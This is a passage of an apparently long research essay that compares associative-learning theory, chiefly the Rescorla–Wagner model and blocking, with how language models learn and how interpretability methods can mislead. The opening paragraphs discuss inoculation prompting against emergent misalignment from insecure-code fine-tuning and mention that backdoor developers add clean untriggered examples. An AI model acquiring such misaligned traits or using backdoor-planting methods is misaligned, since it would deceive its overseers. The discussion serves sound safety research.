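One suggested answer is that negation neglect concerns the exact claim in the documents, whereas inoculation often aims to stop a narrow behaviour from leading to other behaviours. Tan and colleagues' insecure-code models fit this answer, since they still wrote insecure code but lost most of the broader misalignment. The Spanish experiment does not fit, because the training answers contained Spanish and inoculation still suppressed it.

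Blocking suggests another answer. The instruction "You always speak in Spanish" makes Spanish words much more probable, but a warning that a document is false does little to make its particular claims more probable. Most of the prediction error remains, so the model learns the claims. This is also a hypothesis, which researchers could test by measuring how much different disclaimers raise the probability of a claim before training.

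Research on backdoors suggests adding good examples without the inoculation prompt. Developers of deliberate backdoors usually include good examples without the trigger, while ordinary inoculation puts its prompt on every example. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples under neutral, unrelated and negated prompts, and reports that fewer prompts then bring back the unwanted trait. All three explanations predict some improvement, so this result does not distinguish between them.

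### An experiment to separate the explanations

An extension of the Alice and Bob experiment could separate them. Researchers would first teach a model several invented names, each in the same number of examples, with answers in Spanish in 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of a name's examples. They would then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on capitalised Spanish under each name and test each copy without any name. Because the names would be equally familiar and distinctive, differences in protection should come from their links with Spanish.

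| Explanation | Spanish without the name | Capitals without the name | Effect of introducing the capitalised Spanish gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla–Wagner model | Less, in proportion to the name's earlier link with Spanish | Partly reduced, by the same amount for every name | None on the final result |
| Indiscriminate conditionalization | Equally reduced for every name | Reduced as much as Spanish | None predicted |
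| One latent cause per situation | Reduced if the name marks a separate situation | Reduced together with Spanish | Both traits spread more |

Another condition would test whether a prompt only has to mention the trait to protect against it. If "You never speak in Spanish" protects as well during training as "You always speak in Spanish", the prompt's relevance to the trait matters more than whether it elicits the trait. Under the Rescorla–Wagner model with a fixed α, the negative instruction should protect no better than an irrelevant prompt. Researchers should measure the probabilities of fixed test answers, as Tan and colleagues did in some experiments, because counting sampled answers could miss a weak link between a name and Spanish.

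## Testing the borrowed theories and methods themselves

A conditioning model may fail to describe a neural network because it already described animals poorly. Methods from neuroscience can fail too, even on a machine whose design researchers know completely.

### The record of the Rescorla–Wagner model

Researchers cited the Rescorla–Wagner model more than 330 times between 1981 and 1985 and more than 480 times between 1995 and 1999, according to *Theories of Associative Learning* (2001). It earned this attention by explaining many effects besides blocking. For example, rats don't learn to fear a tone if shocks are just as likely without it. In the model, this happens because the experimental box is also a cue, and it takes most of the associative strength because it is present for every shock. The model also explains how a cue can come to predict that an outcome will not happen. If the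 outcome follows cue A alone but not A and X together, A ends with a strength of 1 and X with −1.

In 1970 and 1971, Rescorla confirmed two predictions that earlier theories had not made, overexpectation and superconditioning. Dawson's perceptrons failed to reproduce overexpectation. In an example of superconditioning, cue X has a strength of −1 and appears with a new cue, B, before the outcome. The error is 1 − (−1) = 2, so B gains twice as much on the first trial as it would have alone.

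*Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Miller, Barnet and Grahame, 1995) reviewed the model's successes and failures and traced the failures to its assumptions. Besides spontaneous recovery, three well-known failures can each be derived in one line of arithmetic.

| Procedure | Prediction error | What the model predicts | What learners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new cue appears alone many times before training | 0 − 0 = 0 | No effect on later learning | Animals learn about the cue more slowly (latent inhibition) |
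| X, with a strength of −1, appears alone | 0 − (−1) = 1 | X returns to zero | X largely keeps its effect |
| A and B precede the outcome together, then A precedes it alone | Applies only to A | B keeps its strength | People come to expect the outcome less after B (backward blocking) |

By 1995, researchers were judging neural network models of learning by whether they were equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner model, and often built in the delta rule to make them equivalent. Miller, Barnet and Grahame objected that the model's usefulness in stimulating research did not make it correct or make its predictions a good standard for other models. The table supports their objection. A network that exactly matches the Rescorla–Wagner model also reproduces its mistakes about animals. For example, a DeltaNet layer with an empty state, like the Rescorla–Wagner model, has an error of zero when a cue appears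 without an outcome, so it can't show latent inhibition.

### Fifteen failures to obtain blocking

Blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, wanted a reliable blocking procedure for studying the brain and ran 15 experiments on mice and rats without finding one. One group of animals first learned that cue A predicted a shock or food, while a control group learned the same about cue B. Both groups then received A together with a new cue, X, and the same outcome. The first group did not respond significantly less to X than the control group in any of the experiments.

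The last experiment repeated a published study as exactly as possible, with 60 rats and a preregistered plan. The rats had 150 pairings of a sound with food, then 50 pairings of a sound and a light with food. Neither group responded to the light afterwards, although both learned about it when the light alone later came before food. Across all 15 experiments, the results were about eight times as probable without a blocking effect as with one. Maes and colleagues suggested that journals may have published too few failures to find blocking, though they did not deny that it exists.

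In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Fabian Soto replied that newer theories explain most of these results. In ten of the experiments, A and X were cues for the same sense, such as two sounds. In several newer models, an animal treats a pair of similar cues partly as a single new thing, so what it learned about A only partly carries over to the pair.

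A simplified version shows how this weakens blocking. Let s be the fraction of A's strength that carries over to the pair, and also the fraction of the pair's strength that carries over to X alone. After full training on A, the pair predicts s, which leaves an error of 1 − s for the pair to learn. The response to X alone is then

s(1 − s) after training on A, and s in the control group

The blocking index then equals s. In an influential model by John Pearce, s is ½, so the responses are 0.25 and 0.5. If s were 0.2, the responses would be 0.16 and 0.2, a difference that a small experiment would probably miss. For a DeltaNet layer that rescales its keys, s is 1/√2, so the same formulas give the limit of 0.71.

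Soto attributed three more failures to a lack of response to X even in the control group, which left no response for blocking to reduce. He suggested that the two remaining failures, both in mice, were due to chance or an unusually noticeable tone.

In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues rejected this explanation. If little carried over between A, X and the pair, both groups should have responded weakly to X (in the formulas above, the control response is only s). But in the experiments with cues for the same sense, both groups responded strongly. One of the models Soto cited predicts strong responses because it assigns A, X and the pair to one hidden cause. However, that model does not easily explain the many published experiments that did find blocking or overshadowing with cues for the same sense.

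Maes and colleagues also calculated that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, so the chance of ten failures in a row was below 0.01%. But they based the 70% on the effects in published studies. If journals favour successful experiments, as Maes and colleagues suspected, the published effects are probably larger than the true ones. If each experiment had only a 20% chance of detecting blocking, ten failures in a row would happen about 11% of the time. Such a bias would weaken their statistical argument, but it would also mean that blocking is a smaller effect than the literature implies.

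Neither side could cite a direct test in rodents of whether blocking is weaker when the cues share a sense, and studies of bees suggest that this makes little difference. Overshadowing also varies with the experimental procedure. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite experiments in which it diminished with longer training, longer cues, shorter gaps between trials or a less reliable outcome.

A network that fails to show blocking may therefore still learn like an animal. Researchers need to compare it with animals that had a similar amount of training and similarly related cues. Soto points out that the evidence for a shared prediction error does not depend on blocking alone, because the error also explains the other competition effects. Researchers should test a network on several of these effects and on some that the Rescorla–Wagner model fails to predict, such as latent inhibition.

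### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how a known machine works. They studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and game consoles. It has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

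They first disabled one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were necessary for all three games, but others were necessary for only one. Those others perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games happens to need. A researcher who didn't know the chip's design might wrongly conclude that it contains transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong.

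Recordings from the transistors were also misleading. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function was not to represent brightness. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors at once did identify the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of the analyses showed how the chip combines simple operations to carry out a program.

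More data would not have helped Jonas and Kording, who could already record every transistor and repeat any experiment exactly. Researchers have the same access to language models, and it does not protect them from similar mistakes. The correlation between a Llama feature and the temporal-difference (TD) error resembles the correlation between a transistor's activity and pixel brightness. The drop in accuracy after researchers set "value neurons" to zero resembles a game's failure to boot after a transistor is disabled.

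Better experiments could avoid some of these mistakes. If a transistor were necessary for only one of three games, testing it on 100 programs would probably show that it was not specific to that game. As with the value neurons, changing a signal to a chosen value is also more informative than destroying it. Suppose a researcher thinks part of a chip holds a number the chip is about to add. If that is right, replacing a 3 with a 5 should increase the total by exactly 2, while disabling the part would only produce an error.

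Researchers can also test a method on small networks built to follow a known procedure. For instance, they could build one network that estimates payouts by counting wins and another that uses TD errors, then search both for a TD-like feature. If the search found equally good matches in both, such a match in Llama would be poor evidence of TD learning.

### Marr's three levels

Many disagreements about whether a network works like an animal mix different kinds of explanation. The neuroscientist David Marr divided explanations of systems that process information into the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) introduces these levels with Marr's example of bird flight. The principles of lift explain why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it.

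| Level | Question | Animal in a conditioning experiment | DeltaNet layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the problem, and what is the ideal solution? | Predict the outcome from the cues | Return the right value for a key |
| Algorithmic | Which steps and stored quantities approximate that solution? | Disputed; the Rescorla–Wagner update is one candidate | Subtract the old readout from the new value and store the difference |
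| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Neurons and their connections | Arithmetic on a computer chip |

Two learners can solve the same computational problem with different algorithms. One follows the Rescorla–Wagner model and discards each trial after updating its associative strengths. The other stores every trial and looks for the smallest strengths that fit them all. In an ordinary blocking experiment, cue A is first paired with the outcome alone, and then A and B are paired with it together. Both learners end with a strength of 1 for A and 0 for B, so this experiment can't distinguish them.

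Reversing the training order can distinguish the two learners. After training on the pair, the Rescorla–Wagner learner gives both cues a strength of 0.5. Further training on A alone raises A to 1 and leaves B at 0.5. The learner that remembers everything still arrives at A = 1 and B = 0, so it shows backward blocking, as people do. A DeltaNet layer whose keys do not overlap must behave like the Rescorla–Wagner learner. A model with softmax attention can attend to every trial in its prompt, so it could behave like the learner that remembers everything. Testing backward blocking in a prompt would therefore reveal more about the algorithm than testing ordinary blocking.

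Griffiths and colleagues make a similar argument about symbols. Psychologists have long taken people's ability to combine ideas and produce new sentences as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules. Neural networks without built-in rules can now do these things too. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure not found in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that this behaviour no longer shows that people use symbols at the algorithmic level. Symbolic systems may still describe the problem at the computational level, especially since these networks learned from language and computer code. The Rescorla–Wagner model could likewise describe what a language model achieves without describing its steps, as it does for the learner that only counts wins and plays.

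The levels are not independent, however. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few physical limits, such as the energy cost of activity, greatly restrict which algorithms a brain can use. In their example, a small network sorts four points into two classes, which are also separated along an extra coordinate by an adjustable distance. When the distance is large, the network uses this coordinate and needs only two hidden units. When the distance is small, it uses one hidden unit for each point. The outputs are correct in both cases, but the activity of single units shows which method the network uses. Whittington and Dorrell say their general claim still needs much more evidence, particularly for abilities such as vision, where the algorithm is unknown.

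### Does deep learning support associationism?

Associationism is the view that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that deep learning has largely defeated the decades-old objection that associative learning is too weak to explain language or reasoning. His argument concerns supervised learning, in which a system makes a guess, compares it with a target and adjusts itself to reduce the error.

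Researchers have turned very different tasks into problems of this kind. A language model predicts a token in a text, and the actual token is the right answer. An image generator learns to predict the random noise added to a picture, and can then make new pictures by removing noise step by step. A game-playing program can learn to predict how promising a position is, using its own estimate of a later position as the target. In each case, gradient descent makes many small changes in response to errors. Rothschild sees this as support for the associationist ideas that learning is gradual and driven by errors and that one learning rule can work across many domains.

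He does not extend this support to the rest of the system. Image-recognition networks often work because engineers built them to process every small area of a picture the same way, and language models depend on attention mechanisms. Associationist psychologists proposed nothing like these architectures. A trained model's step-by-step reasoning looks little like conditioning, even if conditioning-like training produced it. A shared learning rule is also compatible with innate knowledge, so the success of deep learning does not show that children start without any.

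Rothschild's conclusion about people depends on AI systems being useful models of human learning. One reason to doubt that they are is the amount of data they train on. Griffiths and colleagues report that language models often train on trillions of tokens, while a person needs an estimated 10 million to 100 million words. Language models trained on amounts closer to a child's are much less capable. Deep learning therefore shows that error-driven learning can produce fluent language, but not yet that it can do so from a child's experience.

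Richard Sutton, who developed TD learning, objects to the comparison itself. In a 2025 interview that Rothschild quotes, he said that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature" and pointed out that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild agrees that nature does not provide labelled examples, but replies that animals could make their own targets from experience. A brain that predicts what it will sense next can use what it then senses as the target, and TD learning also makes its own targets.

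The disagreement is partly about what counts as supervised learning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the outcome λ serves as the target for the prediction, and a puff of air can supply it without a teacher. Conditioning is therefore supervised learning in Rothschild's broad sense but not in Sutton's. Rothschild recognises that the broad sense could become trivial, because almost any learning problem provides some measure of success. He claims that researchers found versions of these problems that networks could solve, which was not guaranteed. He notes that deep networks still do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them.

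### When similar scores hide different processes

In 2023, *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, began a public debate among vision researchers about how much a network's match with people reveals. Networks that classify photographs predicted human errors and brain activity better than any other available model, and many researchers considered them the best models of human vision. Bowers and colleagues argued that these predictions did not show which features of the images produced the match, and that the networks failed to explain most findings from psychological experiments.

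People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many networks rely heavily on texture. If shape and texture indicate the same answer in 95% of a set of photographs, a system that uses only shape and one that uses only texture will agree on at least 95% of them. To distinguish the two systems, an experimenter has to make pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

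The published replies defended different parts of the research. James DiCarlo and colleagues favoured public benchmarks that compare models with brains and behaviour, wanted to add more tests to them, and criticised Bowers and colleagues for not offering an alternative model. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of some networks does not refute the whole approach. Felix Wichmann and colleagues held that a good model should both predict and explain, and expected networks to improve quickly.

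These replies are good reasons to keep using neural networks in vision research, but a high score is still not evidence of a shared process. Researchers can adapt the approach when any one network fails, so the evidence has to come from what a particular network predicts. Conditioning experiments have an advantage because they allow the kind of controlled comparison that Bowers and colleagues wanted. A blocking experiment, for example, changes only how well another cue predicts the outcome.

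*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes the same difficulty in newer models. Ptolemy's theory accurately predicted the planets' movements but explained them wrongly. Similarly, networks trained on simulated orbits predicted the orbits well but failed at related physics problems. The paper also discusses Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur outperformed older psychological models on new participants, but critics found that it could sometimes predict choices without any information about the task, by using patterns in earlier choices.

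### What a name like "dopamine neuron" implies

Researchers often name parts of networks after what they seem to respond to. Serre and Pavlick mention "cat neurons" in vision models and a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" in language models, and compare them with cells in the human brain that respond to a particular person or landmark, such as Jennifer Aniston or the Sydney Opera House. Such a name describes what activates the part, and a researcher can check it by giving the system other inputs.

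Xu and colleagues' "dopamine neurons" share only one property with biological dopamine neurons, which is that their activity follows changes in expected success. Biologists identify dopamine neurons by the chemical they release, regardless of what they respond to. The biological cells also send dopamine to many other neurons, and activating them can cause learning. The name suggests useful further experiments, but readers may assume that someone has already done them.

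Calling a single number in a language model a neuron also assumes that the number has a meaning by itself. Suppose two numbers in a network hold its expected reward, v, and an unrelated quantity, u. An engineer could replace them with

(v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2

and change the weights before and after them to compensate. The network's outputs would be the same as before, but neither number would now be a "value neuron".

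According to Whittington and Dorrell, brains tend to avoid such mixtures because firing rates can't be negative and activity uses energy. Under these two limits, giving each independent quantity its own neuron often takes the least energy. The residual stream numbers that Xu and colleagues studied can be negative, so this argument is no reason to expect each of them to have a separate meaning. A sparse autoencoder imposes both limits, so its features may be easier to interpret than single numbers in the residual stream, but the limits are part of the autoencoder and not of the language model.
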